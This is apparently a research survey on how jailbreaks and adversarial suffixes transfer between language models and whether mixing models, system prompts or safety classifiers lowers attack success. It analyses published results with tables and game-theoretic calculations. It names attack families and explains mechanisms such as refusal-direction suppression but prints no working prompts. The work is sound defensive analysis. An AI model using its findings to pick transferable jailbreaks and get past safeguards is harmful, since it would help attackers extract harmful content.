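But CIPA does not measure how strong an attack is. An attack that works 1 percent of the time on every model gets the same score as one that always works on every model. Each score also covers only one attack, so it does not show whether the models that resist one attack are vulnerable to another. All 13 attacks scored between 0.11 and 0.16, and a defender could not use those scores to choose a mixture.

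The second measure is the *transfer ratio* γ. It divides an attack's success rate on the target, η, by its success rate on the source, α:

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}.$$

To measure both rates, the researchers developed prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, then sent them to Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B. These are some of the averages:

| Attack | Average transfer rate | Average γ |
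|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| PAIR | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| DrAttack | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| CipherChat | 3.7% | 0.14 |

LLM-Adaptive has the highest transfer rate of the 13 attacks, but its γ is below one half because it works so well on most of its source models. DrAttack has the highest γ but transfers only 11.4 percent of the time, so a defender who ranked threats by γ would put a minor threat first.

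A γ above 1 means the prompts work better on the target than on the source. According to *SoK*, this probably happens when the source has stronger safeguards, so prompts that fail on it still get past a weaker target. Averaging the ratios exaggerates the effect. DrAttack succeeds on Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 2.5 percent of the time, so a transfer rate of 10 percent from that model to another would count as a ratio of 4.

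The 43 percent is also an average over pairs of models. Some targets may have resisted the attack, so the average cannot be used to find the floor. All the targets are open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the figure is no guide to transfer between the largest commercial models.

### Transfer to and from more robust models

The 40 jailbreaks from gpt-oss-120B also give rates for newer commercial models. All 40 had received the top score on the source.

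| Target | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

*JailBound* developed its prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and found a similar order. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the most resistant, Google's were in between, and several open-weight models were much more vulnerable. Average success rates for four Llama models ranged from 24.0 to 50.2 percent, with the highest rate on the smallest model. The prompts came from two kinds of search, and those from the search that optimized harder for success on Qwen2.5-14B transferred less well to every target listed.

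A table with only one source cannot show any gain from mixing models from different companies. With a single exploit on the list, the floor equals the attacker's success rate against the most resistant model, so the defender should run that model alone. In the table above, that is Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 15 percent. To find out whether adding GPT-5 would help, the defender would also need to know how often jailbreaks developed on Claude work on GPT-5.

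Dziemian and colleagues took successful injections from a public competition with 13 models and tested them on those 13 models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to break, and only 44 of the injections had succeeded on it. Their success rates on the other models ranged from 44 to 81 percent. Injections that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1 percent of the time.

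This asymmetry reduces the benefit of mixing models. If every exploit for a robust model also worked on all weaker models, the models would resemble a single safety classifier set at different cutoffs, and no mixture could do better than the most robust model. The competition data come close to this pattern. The 44 injections developed on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least half the time when retried on it, and an attacker who sent one of them at random would succeed at least 44 percent of the time against any mixture of the 15 models.

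This floor applies only where an attacker has such an injection. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and 0.5 percent of their attempts on it succeeded. Contestants could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have made transfer look stronger than it would be for attacks developed separately. Because the sample has only 44 attacks, the true rates could differ from the measured ones by 10 percentage points or more.

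### A worked mixture of four models

*ContextualJailbreak* is one of the few sources that report transfer rates for every pair of language models tested. It searched for jailbreaks on four open-weight models, using 50 harmful behaviors, and replayed the jailbreaks found on each model against the other three. In the table below, success means a score of at least 4. The diagonal entries come from the search itself, which allowed up to 100 attempts per behavior.

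| Configuration | Exploit from Qwen3-8B | Exploit from gpt-oss-20B | Exploit from Llama 3.1 70B | Exploit from gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 82% | 92% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16% | 100% | 8% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 70% | 100% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2% | 24% | 6% | 90% |

Each exploit here is the collection of jailbreaks found on one model. To use an exploit, an attacker looks up the jailbreak for the behavior they want and sends it.

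No mixture of the models can lower the worst-case attack success rate below 46 percent, because the exploit from gpt-oss-120B succeeds at least that often on every model. The best single model is gpt-oss-120B, with a worst-case rate of 90 percent. Mixing can therefore reduce the worst-case rate by at most 44 percentage points.

The mixture excludes Qwen3-8B because all four exploits succeed less often against a coin toss between Llama and gpt-oss-120B than against Qwen3-8B. Their success rates against the coin toss are 33, 47, 53 and 68 percent.

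The best mixture uses Llama for 58.9 percent of requests, gpt-oss-120B for 27.3 percent and gpt-oss-20B for 13.9 percent. Against this mixture, the exploits from these three models each succeed 61.6 percent of the time, and the exploit from Qwen3-8B succeeds 40.4 percent of the time. The attacker can guarantee a success rate of 61.6 percent by using the exploits from Llama, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B with probabilities of about 23, 63 and 14 percent, so 61.6 percent is the value of the game.

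| Defense | Attacker's best success rate |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B alone | 90.0% |
| All four models equally often | 69.5% |
| Best mixture of Llama and gpt-oss-120B | 63.2% |
| Best mixture of all four | 61.6% |

Mixing models gains 28.4 points, nearly all of it from two models. Llama handles most of the requests, even though its own exploit always defeats it, because it resists the exploit from gpt-oss-120B better than any other model does. The smaller gpt-oss model helps less because 72 percent of the jailbreaks from gpt-oss-120B also work on it. The gain is possible because, unlike in the competition data, the exploit from the most robust model is only about half as effective on Llama.

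The paper describes the replayed jailbreaks as successful, so the replays may have left out behaviors on which the search failed. If so, the 90 percent on the diagonal should be 100, which would raise the game value slightly, to 63.2 percent. Sampling error matters more, because with 50 behaviors, a measured rate of 46 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points.

The choice of judge threshold matters most. If only a score of 5 counts as success, the attacker's worst-case success rate against the best single model is 72 percent, no exploit transfers to another model more than 24 percent of the time, and transfer to gpt-oss-120B is at most 4 percent. Using all four models equally often would limit the attacker's success to at most 36.5 percent. In this experiment, mixing therefore appears to cut the attacker's success by about a third, or by at least half, depending on how much help counts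 as harmful.

The averages also omit results for individual behaviors. Jailbreaks from gpt-oss-120B work on 72 percent of behaviors on gpt-oss-20B, 46 percent on Llama and 90 percent on gpt-oss-120B itself. If these rates cover the same 50 behaviors, a single jailbreak defeats all three models on between 8 and 46 percent of them. On those behaviors, mixing the three models offers no protection. An attacker who chose the best of the four exploits for each behavior could do better than 61.6 percent overall. The researchers shared their full collection of attacks only with the affected providers, so outsiders cannot calculate the matching penny gap.

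In the larger table in *SoK*, which covers 13 attacks and ten models, the floor is 28.0 percent, the best single model is at 64.0 percent and the game value is 39.3 percent. The best mixture sends 46.4 percent of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash, 25.5 percent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18.7 percent to Qwen2.5-Max and 9.4 percent to o1-mini. The attacks have the lowest average success rate against o1-mini, but it gets the smallest share of the four because ReNeLLM succeeds against it 68.5 percent of the time.

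These entries come from running each attack directly on each model, so they are not transfer rates. Several of the attacks also adjust their prompts to the model's answers. An attacker facing a mixture has to choose a prompt before knowing which model will receive it, so the true game value for these attacks could be below 39.3 percent.

Both calculations cover only the attacks on their lists. *ContextualJailbreak* also tested an older attack, Crescendo, which succeeded between 56 and 78 percent of the time on each of the four models. Like the attacks in the larger table, Crescendo adapts to its target, so it does not fit the single-attempt model exactly. But if it kept those rates against a randomly chosen model, adding it to the list would raise the floor from 46 to 56 percent, and the game value might rise too. The list also contains no exploit developed against all four models at once.

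## Why some jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes transfer

Measuring how many exploits models share requires running every exploit on every model and judging the answers, so it would help defenders to know in advance which models are likely to share them. Two recent studies looked for internal signs of this. One compared how pairs of models represent harmless text, and the other examined what adversarial suffixes change inside a model.

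### Jailbreak strength and model similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A language model scored each of the roughly two million answers from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful).

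The researchers summarize the ten scores $r_1, \dots, r_{10}$ in two ways. A prompt's *strength* on a model is the average score, and its *success* is the highest:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} r_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max_j r_j.$$

A prompt that gets one perfect score and nine zeros has a success of 1 but a strength of only 0.1. The difference matters because answers to the same prompt vary a lot. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

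A prompt counts as working on the target model if its success is at least 0.5, and one harmful answer in ten is enough to reach that threshold. A prompt with a 10 percent chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt would pass 65 percent of the time. The results therefore describe an attacker with ten attempts, whereas the game value is for an attacker with one.

To measure similarity, the researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model. They recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output, at the end of each prompt and about four fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models are similar if they tend to place the same prompts close together. If $G_A$ is the set of all links from a prompt to its neighbors in model A, and $G_B$ is the same for model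 B, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

If the models agree on an average of *c* neighbors out of 100, the similarity is *c*/(200 − *c*). Agreement on 67 neighbors gives a similarity of about 0.5, and the researchers rarely saw a higher value. Two models that picked neighbors at random would agree on about one, for a similarity of 0.005. The measure compares only lists of neighbors, so it works for models of different sizes and designs, but it requires access to their internals.

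### What similarity predicts

The researchers next measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts whether it works on another (the target), using a standard score called the *AUROC*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. A score of 1 means that strength on the source perfectly separates the prompts that work from those that fail, and 0.5 means that it is no better than guessing.

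Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs. Because their similarity measure is the same in both directions, the researchers averaged the two results for each pair, leaving 190.

Highly similar models never had weak transfer by this score, but dissimilar models sometimes had strong transfer. High similarity therefore suggests that two models are vulnerable to the same prompts, but models with low similarity may also share vulnerabilities.

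The AUROC measures ranking, however, and is not a transfer rate. Suppose 100 prompts vary in strength on a source model and 40 of them are strong. Here are three possible targets:

| Prompts that work on the target | AUROC | Strong prompts that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 strongest | 1.0 | 12.5% |
| The 40 strongest | 1.0 | 100% |
| 90 of the 100, regardless of strength | 0.5 | 90% |

The first two targets have the same perfect score, but mixing could help much only with the first. The third would score as weak transfer, although nearly every prompt works on it. So a defender can't calculate a floor or a game value from the score.

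Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the researchers found a much tighter relationship, with transfer rising fairly steadily as similarity increased. They take this as a sign that the effect gets stronger with scale. That may be true, but only six of the 20 models are that large. Those six form 15 pairs, four of them within the same family, so a few closely related models could account for much of the trend. The researchers also chose to measure similarity at the layer where it best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

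In a seminar talk, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose and said similarity might be a proxy for something else. Models from the same family were more similar, as one would expect if they learned from the same data or from each other. They may also have had similar safety training, which could make them vulnerable to the same jailbreaks even if their representations of harmless text have no effect.

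A listener at the talk raised the related objection that a model would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different requests. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker basis for comparison, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. His reply answers the worry that the measure only detects similar refusals, but not the listener's counterexample. The counterexample is less troubling for a defender than it seems, because most jailbreaks that defeat the trained version would probably also work on the untrained one, so mixing the two would still be a bad idea.

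### Training one model on another's harmless answers

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They used *distillation*, in which a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model's answers. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, mixed with 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful ones, which helped preserve its safeguards. The training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

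The experiment used three pairs of models from different families. With Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the number of neighbors the models shared rose from about 44 in every 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

Transfer from student to teacher also rose in all three pairs, this time on a measure closer to a success rate. The researchers took the prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose at every threshold they tried, both for the original 10,329 prompts and for adversarial suffixes developed on the student. In his talk, Angell described the gains on the original prompts as somewhat marginal, though larger for the largest pair. With the suffixes, transfer improved slightly for the smallest models and by about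 half or more for the others.

This result supports a causal reading, in which two models share more exploits because they represent text more similarly. The 2025 version of the paper states that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer. The abstract of the version accepted at a 2026 machine learning conference, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), more carefully states that increasing similarity "systematically increases" transfer. The change seems justified because the result has other possible explanations.

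### Other explanations for the distillation result

The teacher stays the same throughout the experiment, so distillation can't change how well any of the original prompts works on the teacher. It can only change which of those prompts count as strong on the student. Transfer could rise because the student starts refusing prompts that never worked on the teacher.

Angell gave the example of AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak that had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but was much weaker on Llama 3.1 8B. After distillation from Llama, Qwen began to refuse AIM too. Qwen's own refusals in the training data may have contributed, since Angell said that training on the harmless answers alone breaks the student model's safeguards.

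Suppose 900 prompts work on a student model. Of these, 300 use a jailbreak that always fails on the teacher, and half of the other 600 also work on the teacher. The transfer rate is 300/900, or 33 percent. If the student learns to refuse the first 300, the rate rises to 300/600, or 50 percent. The two models still share the same 300 exploits, and the student is now harder to break, so a defender who randomizes between the two models would be no worse off despite the higher transfer rate.

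The suffixes developed on the student are better evidence because they are new prompts, not a new selection from the old ones. But they don't rule out that fine-tuning itself made the student a better model for developing attacks, regardless of which model was the teacher. When a listener asked whether Qwen had inherited its resistance to AIM from Llama or acquired it as a side effect of fine-tuning, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell. A useful control would be to train the same student on a third model's answers and see whether transfer to the original teacher increases just as much.

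In the experiment's one control for similarity, distillation between two Llama models of different sizes barely changed how similar they were. If transfer also changes little in such cases, fine-tuning alone is unlikely to be the cause.

A further complication is that similarity rose quickly and leveled off well before training ended, while transfer did not follow the same curve. The researchers suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. That is plausible, but it means their measure captures only part of what drives transfer. The experiment makes it more likely that similarity helps cause transfer, but with three pairs of models and one training setup, it does not establish how large the effect is.

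### Shared inputs and separate representations

Another explanation is that transfer depends on what the attacker changes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on the input, such as a prompt or an altered image, from attacks that directly change a model's internal representations. Any model can receive the same input, but internal representations differ between models. The paper proves that this distinction affects transfer between two simple networks that give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently. In its experiments, attacks on internal representations jailbroke the language models they targeted but failed to transfer to others.

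Models with different internals can still share jailbreaks, partly because they can respond to prompts in the same way. If two models gave the same answer to every prompt, any prompt that defeated one would also defeat the other. Real models never match this closely, but to share jailbreaks they only need to respond alike to the prompts that attackers use. Even if attacks that alter a model's internals fail to transfer, that should not reassure a defender, because someone using an ordinary chat window or API can send only inputs.

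The same distinction may explain why image jailbreaks have transferred so poorly. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that each model that accepts images converts them into internal representations in its own way, so an altered image acts much like an attack on one model's internals. Such attacks can transfer when the models' representations are aligned closely enough, which agrees with Angell and colleagues' account. Attacks might then transfer either because models have similar representations or because they respond similarly to the same text.

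### What successful suffixes change inside a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied a single kind of attack in more detail in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B), they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations of suffix and request per model.

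These tests use one model at a time, so they show how close a suffix comes to being a universal jailbreak. Only a smaller test, between Llama 3.2 and Qwen, covers transfer between models, which is the kind that matters for mixing.

The study relies on a model's *refusal direction*, which researchers find by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues showed that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful requests less often. Ball and colleagues used it to define three features:

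- *Refusal connectivity* is how far a request's activations lie along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix.
- *Suffix push* is how far the suffix moves the activations back along that direction.
- *Orthogonal shift* is how far the suffix moves them in all other directions.

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the first is its position along the refusal direction. If a suffix moves a request's activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the refusal connectivity is 5, the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

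A logistic regression fitted to each model's results adjusts for differences in how easy the requests are to jailbreak and how effective the suffixes are. A positive coefficient in the table means that success becomes more likely as the feature increases.

| Feature | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 | −1.26 |
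| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Variation the features explain | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% |

All the coefficients are statistically significant except the one for refusal connectivity on Llama 3.2. Each coefficient corresponds to an increase of one standard deviation in one feature while the others stay at their averages. Such an increase in push multiplies the odds of success by 2.9 on Llama 3.2 and by 37 on Llama 2. This would raise a suffix's chance of success from 1 percent to about 2.8 percent on Llama 3.2 and 27 percent on Llama 2.

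When the features are tested together, push is the only one with a consistent effect. Orthogonal shift increases the chance of success on two models and reduces it on the other two, although it has a positive effect on all four when tested alone. Refusal connectivity matters most on Vicuna, the only model where it has a significant effect when tested alone. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was made for and the new request explains less than 5 percent of the variation on any model.

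Push predicts success, as expected, because the refusal direction is by construction closely related to whether a model refuses, and a suffix that suppresses refusal tends to get an answer. The regression helps explain how suffixes work, but not why the same suffix produces a large push in two separately trained models.

Suffixes developed on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. The features had roughly the same effects in transfer from Llama to Qwen as they had within Qwen. None had a significant effect in transfer from Qwen to Llama, probably because so few of those suffixes worked. The researchers ran 9,900 combinations in each direction, but a single pair of small models is weak evidence about transfer in general.

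Ball and colleagues also tested whether changing these features changes the success rate. They reworded requests and compared the change in each request's refusal connectivity with the change in how often suffixes worked on it. The correlation had the expected sign but was weak, at −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. Connectivity therefore accounts for about 0.6 percent of the variation for Qwen and 3 percent for Llama 3.2.

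In a second test, the researchers adjusted the search for suffixes on Llama 3.2 to favor a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift. The best setting for push raised the success rate from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. The best setting for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45 to 2.65 percent, or from 29 to 53 successes in 2,000 attempts. The relative increases are large, but the rates remain very low. The researchers picked the best of six settings for each comparison, and some of the other settings did worse than the unmodified search.

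The results support the idea that push contributes to a suffix's success on one model. They don't test whether more push makes a suffix work on other models, which is what a defender who mixes models needs to know.

### Ordinary-language jailbreaks and suffixes

Angell and colleagues tested 33 strategies, including role-play, persuasion, ciphers and ready-made suffixes. According to the 2026 abstract, persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. Angell and colleagues suggest that ordinary language exploits representations that many models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of individual models.

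Transfer may also depend on whether the target model can understand the jailbreak. In his talk, Angell described a jailbreak that removes the vowels from a request. A model may fail to understand the result and give a useless answer, so the attack fails even though no safeguard stopped it. If many cipher attacks fail this way, their low transfer partly reflects the models' limited ability, and transfer could increase as defenders switch to more capable models.

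Angell doubted that suffixes and persona jailbreaks work in the same way. Suffixes seem to interfere with the refusal direction, and he was unsure whether this also explains why persona attacks transfer. However, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) provides some evidence for a common mechanism. It compared how different types of jailbreak, including suffixes and fictional or persona-based prompts, change a model's activations. According to *jailbreak steering generalization*, a summary of the work, the researchers could use the change associated with one group of jailbreaks to help prevent jailbreaks from other groups.

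These views are compatible if different jailbreaks affect a model in different ways at first but have similar effects by the point that determines whether the model refuses. Whether a jailbreak transfers would then depend on how many models respond to its wording in the same way. Any capable model can follow a role-play scenario, while the effect of a nonsensical suffix depends on the associations a particular model has learned. This would fit the findings that 40 conversational jailbreaks often transferred to GPT-5 and that many suffixes failed on models trained on people's preferences. But no study described here compares the two types on the same models with equally strong attacks, so the explanation remains tentative.

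### Choosing models to mix

Similarity is most useful for ruling models out. A defender can calculate it by running harmless prompts through each model just once, while the full jailbreak test took 103,290 scored answers per model. If two models are very similar, adding the second is unlikely to help much, and the defender can keep whichever is more robust. If they are dissimilar, the defender still has to measure how often exploits for one work on the other.

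If family is a rough guide to similarity, the four-model table in *ContextualJailbreak* shows that choosing a less similar model can reduce transfer, but doesn't always. Jailbreaks developed on gpt-oss-120B worked almost as often on Qwen3-8B, from a different company, as on the smaller gpt-oss model, but much less often on Llama 3.1 70B. Jailbreaks also transferred far better from the larger gpt-oss model to the smaller one than the other way, which similarity alone can't predict because it is the same in both directions.

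Defenders who use commercial models through an API cannot see the activations, so they have to rely on what they know about how the models are related. The distillation result suggests it is worth asking whether one model learned from another's answers, even if different companies built them. A company that trains a cheap backup model on its main model's output may give the backup many of the same weaknesses. Keeping the main model's weights secret wouldn't prevent this, since the students in the experiment got only ordinary answers from the teacher.

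How reliably a jailbreak works on the model it came from can help a defender decide which ones to test first on other models. A jailbreak that works nine times out of ten on one model is more likely to threaten the others than one that worked once in a long search. Rerunning each known jailbreak several times on its original model takes little effort and helps find the reliable ones, although an unreliable one may still work well on a different model.

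The suffix study is harder to use for this purpose. To measure push, a defender has to run every suffix through a model and examine the activations, and it takes little more work to let the model answer and see whether the attack succeeds. Suffix tests alone are also a poor basis for choosing models, because two models with few suffix vulnerabilities in common could still be vulnerable to the same role-play prompts.

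## Transfer across system prompts and safety classifiers

Running several large models is expensive. A company that uses one model through an API can more easily vary the system prompt, the form of each request, the sampling settings, and the classifiers that screen requests and answers. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) observes that product teams usually tune such safeguards by hand, and proposes an automatic search over combinations of system prompts and a classifier around a single small model.

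He searches for one good combination, while a randomized defense would keep several and choose among them at random. Because the combinations all contain the same model, a jailbreak that exploits the model's own weaknesses may work on every one of them.

### Many configurations from a few parts

A defender with five system prompts and four safety classifiers can pair them into 20 configurations. Suppose the defender draws the prompt and the classifier independently, each with equal probabilities, and a jailbreak must beat both. The jailbreak's success rate is then the share of system prompts it defeats times the share of classifiers it evades.

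| System prompts defeated | Classifiers evaded | Configurations broken | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 20 of 20 | 100% |

Against a jailbreak that works under every system prompt, the 20 configurations protect no better than the four classifiers would with a single prompt. (The multiplication is exact if each classifier gives the same verdict whichever system prompt is in use. That holds for classifiers that read only the request, but those that read the answer may react to differences between answers.)

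Varying one part of a system also cannot undo harm that an exploit has already done elsewhere. Mia and colleagues tested nine jailbreak attacks on two small models inside an AI agent, a system that plans, stores information and uses tools. They found that a defense can block the unsafe final answer while the agent's planning, memory or tool use remains compromised. For example, changing the classifier that screens the final answer does not help if the agent has already sent a harmful email.

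### A random choice among eight chatbots

The earliest tests of moving-target proposals for language models were small, and it is hard to tell from them how much randomization contributed. In *Jailbreaker in Jail* (2023), Chen and colleagues sent each request to eight chatbots, including GPT-4, Google Bard and several versions of Llama 2. A filter scored every answer for quality and toxicity and discarded refusals and harmful answers, and the system returned one of the rest at random.

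The researchers tested four adversarial prompts. One produced harmful answers from three of the eight chatbots, two produced them from one chatbot each, and the fourth produced none. With the defense, the reported success rate fell from 37.5 percent to 0, and the refusal rate fell from as much as 50 percent to 0.

The most effective prompt defeated 37.5 percent of the eight chatbots, so it would have had the same success rate against a random choice among them with no filter. The whole reported improvement over that rate therefore comes from the filter. Once the filter has removed every harmful answer, always returning the highest-scoring answer would be just as safe as choosing one at random.

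Asking all eight chatbots also gives up the computation that mixing normally saves. The attacks were fixed in advance, and nobody tried the obvious attack on this system, which is to write a request whose harmful answer would get through the filter.

### Random decoding settings and system prompts

*FlexLLM* (Chen et al., 2024) takes less compute because it uses only one model. For each request, it varies the system prompt and the *decoding settings*, which determine how random the choice of each word is, how many candidate words the model considers and how long the answer may be. The listed options give 3,990 combinations, and the method adds others close to them.

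Before deployment, the defender runs harmful test prompts under each combination and adjusts its probability based on how often the model refuses. As printed, the procedure lowers a combination's probability the more often the model refuses, which would favor the least safe settings. This is probably a mistake in the description, because elsewhere the paper treats refusals as failed attacks. ChatGPT generates the system prompts by rephrasing a one-sentence instruction to be a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, and the defender keeps the versions that resist the test prompts.

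The researchers tested five open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, using jailbreak prompts from an earlier study that covered 50 harmful requests. They used four attacks. GCG adds an adversarial suffix, PAIR and AutoDAN produce more natural text, and DeepInception places the request in a fictional scenario.

The paper's best-known result is a drop in attack success from 74 percent to 0. The 74 percent appears in the results only as DeepInception's success rate on a model called Dolphin under a competing defense, so it is not an undefended baseline. With no defense, DeepInception succeeded 10 percent of the time in the same comparison.

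All four attacks had a success rate of 0 on two of the other models, Guanaco and Falcon, in the main results, even without a defense. Mia and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a defense by what it adds to the model's existing resistance. By that standard, only Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without the usual safety restrictions, leaves much room for a defense to help.

Even for Dolphin, the size of the gain depends on which attacker the undefended rates assume. The undefended rates in the main results match those for an attacker who can choose the decoding settings, and they average 32.5 percent over the four attacks. For an ordinary attacker, who can't choose the settings, the average is 20 percent. The defense lowers both averages to 14.5 percent. A company that doesn't let users change the decoding settings already faces the ordinary attacker, so its gain is 5.5 percentage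 points rather than 18.

The rates for individual attacks are less certain. One table gives the defense's success rates for PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG and DeepInception as 32, 10, 16 and 0 percent. A second table lists the attacks in a different order but has the same four numbers in the same sequence, so someone may have copied the column without rearranging it.

### What randomization added

A further experiment compared the full defense with two simpler versions. One used a single decoding setting throughout, and the other drew a setting at random for each run. These are the averages over the four attacks:

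| Model | One fixed setting | Random settings | Full defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 50.5% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Guanaco | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Falcon | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

On four of the five models, random settings did about as well as the fixed one. The full defense did better on all five, but it also chooses its settings after testing and varies the system prompt. The gain could come mostly from finding safer settings and better prompts, which the defender could then use every time. A fair test of randomization would compare the full defense with its best single combination of settings and system prompt.

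That test would have to include attacks tailored to particular configurations. Against a fixed list of attack prompts, the average success rate under randomization is the weighted average of the rates for the individual configurations, so at least one configuration does as well or better on its own. Randomization can only help against an attacker who would otherwise target the configuration in use. A study that reports average success over a fixed list therefore cannot show that randomization beats the best single configuration, however many prompts it uses.

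The researchers also report that, on Vicuna, the different attacks tended to work best at the same decoding settings. If so, the defender should avoid those settings, since they are weak against all the attacks and add little uncertainty for the attacker.

The paper tests adaptive attackers in two ways. In the first test, the attacker chose the most favorable decoding settings, which made no difference, as expected when the defender draws the settings. In the second, the attacker could interfere with how the defense recognizes refusals. Two attacks then succeeded 0 percent of the time on Llama 2, but both had also failed every time on the undefended model. The attacker did not search in either test for a prompt that works under many settings and system prompts, the exploit that would defeat this kind of defense.

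### The same jailbreaks under different safeguards

The five comparison defenses in *FlexLLM* are more informative about transfer, because Chen and colleagues tested them all against the same jailbreaks. One splits the words of the request into smaller pieces before the model reads them. Two change the instructions, by adding either a reminder to answer responsibly or examples of refusals. A *perplexity filter* blocks requests to which a small language model assigns low probability. In the last, the model checks its own answer for harmful content. The table shows success rates on Dolphin for attackers who cannot choose the decoding settings.

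| Configuration | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 54% | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Words split into pieces | 46% | 10% | 0% | 56% |
| Reminder added | 58% | 20% | 8% | 66% |
| Example refusals added | 34% | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 54% | 14% | 0% | 6% |
| Model checks its answer | 44% | 10% | 6% | 6% |

PAIR prompts succeed at least 34 percent of the time under every configuration, so no mixture of the six can lower the worst-case success rate below this floor. The configuration with example refusals already reaches the floor on its own, because none of the four attacks succeeds against it more than 34 percent of the time. Randomizing therefore cannot improve on the best single configuration. The floor also equals the best single configuration's worst-case rate when the attacker chooses the decoding settings, where both are 46 percent, and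 on each of the other four models, where both are between 0 and 4 percent.

Mixing safeguards might still help against jailbreaks made specifically for the reminder, the filter or the example refusals, if those jailbreaks failed against the other configurations. Such jailbreaks would raise the worst-case success rates against single configurations, but the table has none because its attack prompts came from a study of the underlying models. Even with mixing, the attack success rate would stay high, because PAIR prompts work much of the time against every safeguard in the table.

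Some safeguards made attacks more successful. DeepInception succeeded on 6 percent of requests without a safeguard and on 66 percent with the reminder. But the same reminder cut PAIR's success from 18 to 6 percent on Vicuna and from 12 to 2 percent on Llama 2. A defender can't assume that a system prompt that helps one model will help another, and a mixture that includes such a prompt may be worse than no mixture.

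The high rates for DeepInception may also reflect a loose test of success. One answer counted as a successful jailbreak, as printed, restates the request and stops at "Here's", before giving any harmful help.

Safeguards that change or screen the text seem to work best against adversarial suffixes. Splitting words and filtering by perplexity each reduced GCG's success from 6 percent to 0, a difference of only three requests out of 50. The perplexity filter had no effect on PAIR, AutoDAN or DeepInception, presumably because their prompts read more like normal text. *SmoothLLM* reported attack success rates below 1 percent on many popular models for its defense, which randomizes the input. That defense relies on the same weakness of machine-generated prompts, so its results may not carry over to jailbreaks in ordinary language.

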